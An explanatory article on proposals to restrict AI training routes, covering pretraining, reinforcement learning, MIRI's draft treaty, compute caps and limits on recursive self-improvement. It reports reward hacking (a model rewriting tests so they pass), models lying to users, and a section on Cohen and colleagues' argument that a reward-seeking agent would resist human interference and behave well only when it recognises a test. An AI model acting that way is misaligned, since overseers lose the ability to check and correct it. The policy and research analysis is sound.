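# Should AI training methods be classified by risk, and some avoided by agreement?

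## How advanced AI is trained and what sorting the routes would mean

A training route is a way of making an AI system more capable. Developers can train a model on more data with more computing power, reward it for completing tasks, use it to do the research for its successor, or publish it so that other people can train it further. The leading companies usually combine several of these. In the second half of 2026, researchers, company leaders and campaigners argued with growing urgency over whether some routes are more dangerous than others, and whether companies and governments could agree to avoid the most dangerous ones. Much of that argument is about technical detail, because anyone who drafts a rule against a method has to define what counts as that method.

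### From raw text to a released model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Nearly all current frontier models are large language models, which use vast sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer sets the parameters at random, then feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, software then computes how badly the model predicted the real sequence and adjusts the parameters to make that sequence more likely, in the hope that the patterns the model learns will help with text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki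 (2026), attributes most of the intelligence of modern AI to this process and regards the other techniques mainly as ways of harnessing it.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is different from following instructions, so developers train it again in a phase called post-training. They commonly start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning (RL). For RL, engineers build environments that each pair a practice task with automatic scoring. One environment might contain a broken program and a set of tests that pass once the program works. The model makes many attempts, the scoring software gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the behavior in the well-rewarded attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026),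 writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things.

The scoring software measures only what its designers specified. A model that rewrites the tests so that they always pass can score as high as one that repairs the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is harder to rule out in longer tasks, where a single score at the end may have to cover thousands of steps. Developers are nevertheless moving toward longer tasks. RL worked first in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and Pachocki discusses extending it to longer tasks and subjects that are harder to check in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

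The relative importance of the training stages has shifted over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, improvements came increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, although more computing power for initial training still helped. By November, OpenAI had just released figures that Raschka (2026) cited as support for the title claim of *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the surrounding software that gives a model tools, files and a way to act) lets it use the knowledge.

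Current models also reason in writing before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, gives the model working space for problems it could not solve in one pass. People or their monitoring software can also read it for signs of cheating or a harmful plan. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. Monitoring the chain of thought works only while the model needs to write its reasoning down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026) on the forum LessWrong, presents evidence that models built on better pretrained predictors can do more without written reasoning. The evidence is a correlation across models, and draganover names changes in architecture as another cause.

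Companies then use their models to do AI research, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Anthropic stated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that AI systems had begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. It proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. In the limiting case, recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the research better still. The difference between assistance and RSI is one of degree, and outsiders have little evidence for judging where a company stands. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access when it examined this question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October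 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The last stage is release, which takes three main forms. A company may keep a model for its own staff. It may sell access while keeping the parameters on servers it controls, so that it can watch for abuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Or it may publish the parameters, called an open-weight release, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are published. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, says in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

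### Loss and perplexity

Since pretraining is practice at prediction, its progress has a natural measure. Take a text of N tokens that the model did not see in training, and write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. Then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. In technical writing, the loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

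Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model is given "I" and assigns "really" a probability of 0.1, then assigns "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, 1.54, is the loss. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, about 4.6, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four or five equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

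Greene uses base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits, about 2.2 per token in the example. (Perplexity is unchanged if 2, rather than e, is raised to that power.) This loss is also the shortest average code length per token with which someone who has the same model could store the sentence without losing information, which is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

Any rule based on this definition would have two limitations. Loss describes only the pretrained model and, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on the RL stage at all. Scores also vary with the test data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, which the writer Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as an objection to using them for regulation. Splitting text into smaller tokens spreads the same uncertainty over more of them, which lowers the average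 loss per token without making the model more capable.

### What a rule can sort by

A rule about advanced AI can be based on the size of the training run, what the finished system can do, what people use it for, or the method used to train it. Lawmakers and companies have based rules on the first three for some years.

Size is the simplest basis for sorting training methods. It is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if that total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks, unless the provider can show that this particular model is an exception. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, which is a large practical advantage.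 However, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from about 2023, calls the amount of computation a potentially unstable proxy for the capabilities that cause concern. It cites a precedent from the 1990s, when American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. As ordinary machines became faster, the government had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

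Capability is closer to what people worry about but harder to measure. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards a common standard for risk tiers. These are categories of expected harm, each with responses that a developer decides on in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. For example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. Most developers assign a system to a tier by testing what it can do. The Oxford group wanted to add estimates of who might misuse the system and how capable they are, and to use scenarios instead of numbers when the numbers would be guesses.

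In the Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues propose that developers classify a system before pretraining, based on a forecast from its computing power, data and architecture. Developers would classify it again at checkpoints during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training, and after release if the threats or the system's abilities change. The training method therefore matters in this scheme only as evidence of how capable the system will be. Two systems with equal expected harm would be in the same tier even if their developers had trained them differently.

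Rules about use are the most familiar kind. Under the AI Act, for example, software that employers use to screen job applicants counts as high-risk, which brings duties regardless of the kind of model it uses. Such a rule does little to address a danger that arises in a laboratory before anyone has used the model for a purpose the law lists.

Method is the least developed basis of the four. Neither the AI Act's compute threshold nor the Oxford tiers rank training methods by danger. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* does classify AI by method, listing at least 11 proposed pathways to advanced AI, including scaling up computation, powerful RL agents, whole-brain emulation, and "seed AI", an older name for a system that improves itself. The paper says this approach lets regulators target the techniques that cause concern, but warns that a law based on today's methods may miss later ones.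 It describes definitions based on dangerous capabilities as the most promising basis for regulation. The 11 pathways are also broad research programmes, which laboratories combine, while the present dispute is about finer choices within one programme, such as what to reward and whether the model's reasoning stays readable.

The same review gives an example of how a rule about means can fail. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s prohibited placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Developers could get around a ban on a training method in the same way if a technique with another name produced an equally dangerous model.

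### The candidate routes

Five routes come up most often as candidates for restriction.

| Route | What the developer does | Danger usually named |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | Trains a stronger predictor with more data and computing power | Abilities that nobody foresaw or tested for |
| Outcome-rewarded RL on long tasks | Rewards the final result and ignores the steps | Reward hacking, and pursuit of ends that nobody intended |
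| Training that makes reasoning unreadable | Trains or designs the model so that its reasoning no longer appears as legible text | Overseers cannot see what the model is planning |
| Recursive self-improvement | Hands the research on each new model to the one before | Capability grows faster than people can check it |
| Open-weight release | Publishes the trained parameters | Others remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |

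Open-weight release is a decision about distribution, since publishing a model does not make it more capable. The table includes it because it determines who can train the model further. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can continue training the model by the other routes, including people who never joined an agreement to avoid them.

The table lists the dangers that critics name, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers still dispute how much RL itself causes misalignment, the pursuit of goals that developers and users did not intend. The routes are also hard to separate. If draganover is right, stronger pretraining also makes written reasoning a poorer guide to what a model is doing, even when nobody intends to hide it. RSI overlaps with all the other routes, because an AI that does AI research may improve pretraining or design RL environments. A restriction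 on one route could therefore also restrict work on another, or leave developers a way around it.

There are four positions on what to do. Supporters of a treaty want states to ban the most dangerous routes outright. Others would limit self-improvement first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a "speed limit" against full recursive self-improvement, one of the principles for legislation that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews. OpenAI's leaders would limit measured capability, whatever the training method. Pachocki proposes thresholds that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Opponents of all these limits would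 leave every route open.

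## The case for banning the most dangerous routes by treaty

Supporters of a ban believe that some ways of building AI lead to systems nobody could control, that nobody could undo the damage, and that only a rule applied before training would come in time. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A revised version of the paper, published in July 2026, has the same limits on training.

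### Why act before training

Because training sets a model's parameters automatically, nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen aim. Scher and colleagues argue that developers have not solved problems much easier than controlling artificial superintelligence. Users can still craft inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and models still cheat for reward and lie to users. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

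Loss of control differs from the other dangers of AI because people could not recover from it. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, engineered diseases or mass unemployment. But if AI systems permanently took power away from people, we could not make the technology safe in the usual way, by learning from accidents.

MIRI's technical governance team would prefer to limit what models can do, according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (November 2025). But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be impossible to contain. The example agreement therefore limits training compute, measured in FLOP, which developers can estimate in advance. They can also forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs, but those forecasts assume that algorithms and data stay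 the same, and nobody can reliably predict dangerous abilities from loss. The team compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

One country could not achieve this alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might reach the same point in a couple of years.

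Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, and say that no other field would accept such a risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Because such an event has no precedent, these estimates are good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously but poor evidence for any particular number. Support for a ban also extends beyond MIRI. Scher and colleagues note in the revised paper that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

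### The MIRI draft, article by article

Article I commits each party not to develop ASI or permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines ASI as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so under the same article the coalition will presume that anyone who breaks the numerical training limits without authorization is trying to build ASI. In practice, those limits matter more than the definition.

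Article III gives the final say to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would maintain the thresholds and definitions. The agency's head can change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states can join the coalition without getting a vote on the council. The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, so either of the two leading powers could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence services to make up for this.

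Article IV contains the limits on training:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Post-training, which includes RL, is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

Article V would allow no more computing power than that of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

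Before starting a run in the monitored tier, a developer would report its code, data and expected FLOP. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities or behavior.

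The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ceiling, and the European threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times the ceiling. MIRI's team did not consider the frontier models of late 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the ceiling below them because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms would make a model of the same size more capable by the time a treaty took effect. The separate ceiling on post-training mainly targets existing models. Many have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but governments could still prevent large modifications.

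Articles V to VII put AI chips under international monitoring, from the factory to the data center, to check that nobody breaks the training limits.

Article VIII restricts research because a ceiling on computation would not hold for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would fall below the 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years. The title of a December 2025 post by MIRI's team suggests that "catch-up" progress, the yearly reduction in the computation later developers need to match an existing capability, might be 60-fold. That would shorten the time to just over a year.

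The article covers four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computing power needed
- methods of training across scattered sites or otherwise evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, with controlled activities allowed to continue under monitoring. Parties could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. They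 acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

Under this definition, Article VIII requires officials to predict how much a line of research would increase capability. Yet MIRI's team rejects limits on capability because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do. The whitelist helps because a technique invented after the treaty would be off the list by default, whatever its effect, but it applies only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

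Articles IX and X cover checking compliance with the research ban, protecting whistleblowers and sharing intelligence, and Article XI covers settling disputes. Article XII, the most drastic, would allow a party to respond to credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build ASI with sabotage or military strikes on the facilities involved. The party would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in an emergency, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate against a measured response. Article XII would also apply to states outside the treaty.

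Under Article XIII, the technical body would test models from the permitted range to see whether the limits were still safe. Article XIV lets the council amend the treaty by consensus and requires a review conference every three years. Article XV lets a state leave with twelve months' notice, but the state would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters. Article XII would still apply to it, so the ban would in effect still bind it.

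Under the treaty, people could still use every model trained before it, including those far above the ceiling, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The technical body could also exempt safe activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even when they involve training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

### Where the draft could fail

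MIRI's team calls its own compute limits a gamble. The world would be betting that nobody could train ASI with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods discovered illegally afterwards. The team says that clusters as small as sixteen chips probably cannot be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues add that an approach to AI that needed far less computation than today's would defeat the limits altogether.

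Developers might also get around a ceiling on training by using more computation afterward, because a model can often do better on a task if it reasons for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined whether this makes such ceilings pointless. On GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models needed about 1.6 million output tokens to match the performance that models trained with ten times the FLOP reached with about 111,000. The gains from longer reasoning also leveled off in every period studied. This suggests that extra reasoning weakens a ceiling on training but doesn't make it useless.

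Ruiloba Portilla found it harder to dismiss the use of models to produce training data. A model can reason at length about many problems, and developers can train a successor of similar size on the best results. The cost of running one standard set of tests fell about 73-fold a year, which suggests that such data is rapidly becoming cheap to produce. One cannot tell from these figures whether companies are already improving models this way. If they are, successive models could become more capable while each training run stayed below the limit.

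The treaty also becomes harder to apply the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of ASI just by running, so they concentrated on preventing new training, which is easier to check than what existing models are doing. Now that models do part of the research on their successors, a treaty that left them in use would probably need the more invasive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

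Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of a successful treaty. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computing and researchers. Since the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the treaty might build ASI before others could stop it. The halt might have to last for decades, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist.

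### The draft treaty published with the book

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has its own draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same ceilings of 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 for post-training, the same monitoring from 10^22, and much of the same wording. It differs mainly in who decides and how much research is illegal.

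The book's treaty would create a global agency with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten with regional balance. Most decisions would need only a majority, so no single power could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is fairer in principle, but it would require the United States and China to accept being outvoted on a matter they may regard as vital to their security. Scher and colleagues instead give the two countries control because no agreement would work without them.

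In the monitored tier, the book's version is easier on developers. If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the developer may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. The book's version also has no whitelist of techniques and does not require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

The research ban in *If Anyone Builds It* is much broader, however. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues would restrict research only if it materially advanced progress toward superintelligence or undermined verification. The broader ban is simpler to apply, since officials would not have to judge how far an improvement leads toward superintelligence, but it would also restrict work that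 only made an existing chatbot cheaper to run.

### Drawing the line at autonomy or at long-term planning

Both treaties sort training mainly by size. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposes a higher limit, with other rules below it, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). He would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and the speed at which a system could run at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. No AI system had exceeded the cap on total computation when Aguirre made the proposal.

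The caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre does not expect them to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across the full range of mental work. Even AGI could cause serious harm, and Aguirre sees the worst danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a very capable chatbot that only answers questions is general and intelligent but not autonomous.

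Companies that built such systems would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove fault. In some cases, executives would face personal criminal liability. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or that its safety and controllability guarantees were sufficient. Aguirre would later add licenses tiered by capability. The lowest tier would require only notification. The highest would require quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development began, which would amount to a ban for any developer that could not provide them.

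Aguirre acknowledges that the caps would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improved, and that better algorithms might make them irrelevant. In a footnote to the essay, he comes closer to proposing a ban on particular routes, writing that it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous work such as AI that can improve itself autonomously or is designed to escape confinement.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on what a system learns to do. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. RL can produce such agents by rewarding results that arrive long after the actions that caused them. Cohen and colleagues argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of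 this kind, and that governments should control the resources needed to make them.

If people can withhold its reward, an agent that seeks as much reward as possible has a motive to stop them from interfering when it gets the chance. Evaluators could test whether it would do so by giving it a real opportunity to escape control, but the test itself could cause a disaster. If the agent has no such opportunity, or recognizes that the opportunity is fake, it does best by behaving well. A safe agent and a dangerous one would then produce the same result, however often the test was repeated.

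The argument applies most clearly to agents that are good at recognizing tests. Weaker agents may give themselves away, and researchers might learn something by examining a model's internal workings instead of its behavior. The argument assumes that RL produces systems that pursue reward over long periods, which is disputed. Still, it gives a reason for regulating the method that does not depend on the size of the training run.

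### One project under three schemes

Suppose a developer trains a medium-sized, 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, each token takes about six operations per parameter, so pretraining uses 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then uses another 3 × 10^23 FLOP on RL, rewarding the model for completing month-long projects in software, science and business. The total is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

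The MIRI draft would forbid the project. The project's total computation is below the general ceiling, but its RL is three times the limit for post-training. This assumes that regulators would count the model's attempts at the tasks as well as the updates to its parameters. They probably would, because the draft's definition of a training run expressly includes RL and repeated self-play. Negotiators might apply the post-training limit only to older models, since that is the purpose Scher and colleagues give for it, and the project would then need approval instead.

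If the developer reduced the RL to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the project would clearly fall into the monitored tier. Inspectors could refuse it, but the month-long tasks would not make it illegal. The whitelist might not stop it either, because MIRI's team expects developers to be able to use algorithms that existed before the treaty.

Aguirre's caps would not affect the project, since its training uses about 1,500 times less computation than the limit. But the finished system would carry out month-long projects in several fields, which suggests autonomy and generality. If it were also highly capable, the developer would face strict liability and, once licensing began, the most demanding requirements. The developer could try to avoid strict liability by arguing that the model was small or had adequate controls.

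Under the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, the month-long tasks would matter most because they train the agent to choose actions for their distant results. The project would be illegal if regulators judged that its resources were enough to produce dangerous capabilities. Cutting the reinforcement learning budget would help only if it brought the project below that threshold.

The order changes for a second project, a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP to predict text and given no RL.

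| Proposal | Medium-sized model, heavy RL on month-long tasks | Same model, RL cut to 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Very large text predictor, no RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Forbidden by the post-training limit | Allowed if inspectors approve | Forbidden |
| Keep the Future Human | Below the caps; strict liability and a license if highly capable | Same | Below the caps; must be reported |
| Cohen and colleagues | Forbidden if capable enough | Forbidden if still capable enough | Outside the ban on agents |

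A limit on size is the easiest rule to state, but it treats very different kinds of training alike. The rule on long-term planning targets the feature that worries its supporters, but regulators would have to decide what counts as long-term. A developer could also train a model on week-long tasks and use other software to link them into a project lasting months, or build a planning agent around the text predictor. Aguirre's approach would handle such combinations better because it covers the finished system, but much of the assessment would therefore come later.

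### Impossible to control, or not yet shown to be controllable?

The strongest version of the case is that superhuman AI cannot be controlled with current methods. The book's title expresses this view, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty similarly calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. But the argument for a treaty can also rest on a weaker premise. The treaty's title refers only to "premature" creation, and Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% risk. They suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment research had years of success and experts agreed that its methods worked, provided there were also strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored project.

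The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. A ban is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the probability of a permanent loss of control without the ban, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the ban. That cost includes lost medical and economic benefits, expanded state surveillance, and the risk that enforcement leads to war. If L is human extinction, p₀ can be far below certainty and the ban may still be justified.

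Supporters of a ban need positive evidence that the risk is substantial, such as the failures of current training, as well as the lack of a proof that control is possible. Many ordinary technologies have not been proved safe in every circumstance either, and the lack of a proof does not show whether p₀ is one in ten or one in a million. Supporters also need reason to think that a ban would reduce the risk, since a treaty that pushed development into secret military projects could leave p₁ almost as high as p₀.

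More severe measures need stronger evidence. Serious doubt about whether a particular system is controllable may be enough to justify making its developer show that it is before training it, because that is a comparatively small burden. Stopping frontier AI worldwide for decades, with airstrikes as a last resort, requires much more confidence in both the danger and the remedy. The harshest provisions of the MIRI draft are much easier to defend for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, although the draft does not logically depend on control being impossible.

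If tests cannot show that a capable planning agent is safe, a rule requiring proof of safety would work as a ban until researchers found another kind of evidence. Someone would also have to decide when that evidence was good enough. The MIRI draft has no end date, and permanently relaxing its limits would require the agreement of both the United States and China, so either government could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied with the evidence.

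## The case for limiting self-improvement first

MIRI's treaty would require governments to agree on almost everything at once, from chip factories to the secrecy of research. Other people who fear losing control of AI want to start by limiting recursive self-improvement (RSI) now, even if governments and companies can agree on nothing else.

Proponents of limiting self-improvement first are mainly concerned about speed. If AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better, capability may grow faster than people can test it or pass laws about it. Limits on other routes to greater capability would also stop working sooner. For example, if AI-run research doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, MIRI's ceiling on training would hold back a given capability for only half as long.

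The other worry is that self-improvement could weaken oversight. People who do research notice odd results as they work, and they can refuse to continue. When AI agents take over the work, fewer people can do either, while the agents' errors may require more checking than before.

### What each supporter would limit

On 24 September 2026, three organizations that work on AI policy, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society, issued a civil-society statement in favor of limiting recursive self-improvement (RSI) first. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had taken up the subject in a speech on 7 September. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on things AI should never be allowed to do. Katanich (2026), reporting for Euronews,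 adds that he also wanted independent checks.

Türk's demand about RSI followed a week later, and Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, took it up. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), agrees with Türk that countries should press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. Brakel, who was responding to a call by heads of government for control of frontier models, also wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a later agreement between the United States and China. The limit on RSI would therefore come first, and a treaty would follow once inspectors had the tools to check it.

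Dario Amodei's version is weaker. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements, one of which is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". *When AI builds itself*, from Amodei's company Anthropic, defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Under that definition, the speed limits alone would let companies hand much of their research to AI, as long as they didn't hand over all of it.

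Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build the technology safely if they take enough care. But Amodei says companies should slow down during "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If those measures are not enough for systems that build their successors, slowing down would delay the danger without removing it.

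Brakel and Amodei thus disagree about whether to limit what companies already do. Brakel wants companies to cut back on self-improvement work now and resume it only when research has shown how to do it safely. Amodei wants a law to stop them from reaching a point that, by Anthropic's account, no one has reached. Brakel's condition for lifting the limit has the same problem as MIRI's treaty, because someone has to judge when the safety research is good enough. But a mistaken limit on RSI would do less harm than a mistaken treaty, because companies could still sell their existing models and train larger ones, as long as people, rather than AI, did enough of the research.

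### How the loop could run away

A simple model shows why supporters single out this route. Let R be the total amount of research done so far, and suppose that AI does all of it. Accumulated research makes AI better, and better AI does research faster, so the speed of research depends on R:

dR/dt = R^r

The exponent r describes how strongly past research speeds up new research. Each time R doubles, research becomes 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before.

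Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 78 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | About two weeks | 3.3 years |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 41 months for r = 1.5. In reality, some constraint outside the model would eventually limit growth. When r is below 1, research still speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Automation could still be dangerous in that case, because a company that replaced its researchers with much faster AI would make a sudden jump at the start, and safety work might not keep up.

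In this model, a speed limit holds research at a constant speed, however good the AI becomes. R then grows linearly, so its doublings take 12 months, then 24, then 48. The limit would work whatever the value of r, which is useful because nobody knows that value.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling would take 0.87 times as long as the last. Researchers base such estimates on how fast algorithms improved as research effort grew. But human researchers did that work, and their numbers and computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains.

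The model also leaves out computing power and time. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, no matter how many AI researchers it has, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects both obstacles to slow progress but found plausible ways around them. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers might keep shortening both. Forethought therefore thinks the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

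If each doubling in the example requires at least one three-month training run, and r is 1.5, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 8.5, then 6, then 4.2, and reaches three months at the fifth doubling. It then stays at three months, so R no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, but it still increases sixteenfold every year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how far the self-improvement loop has gone is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic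 gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

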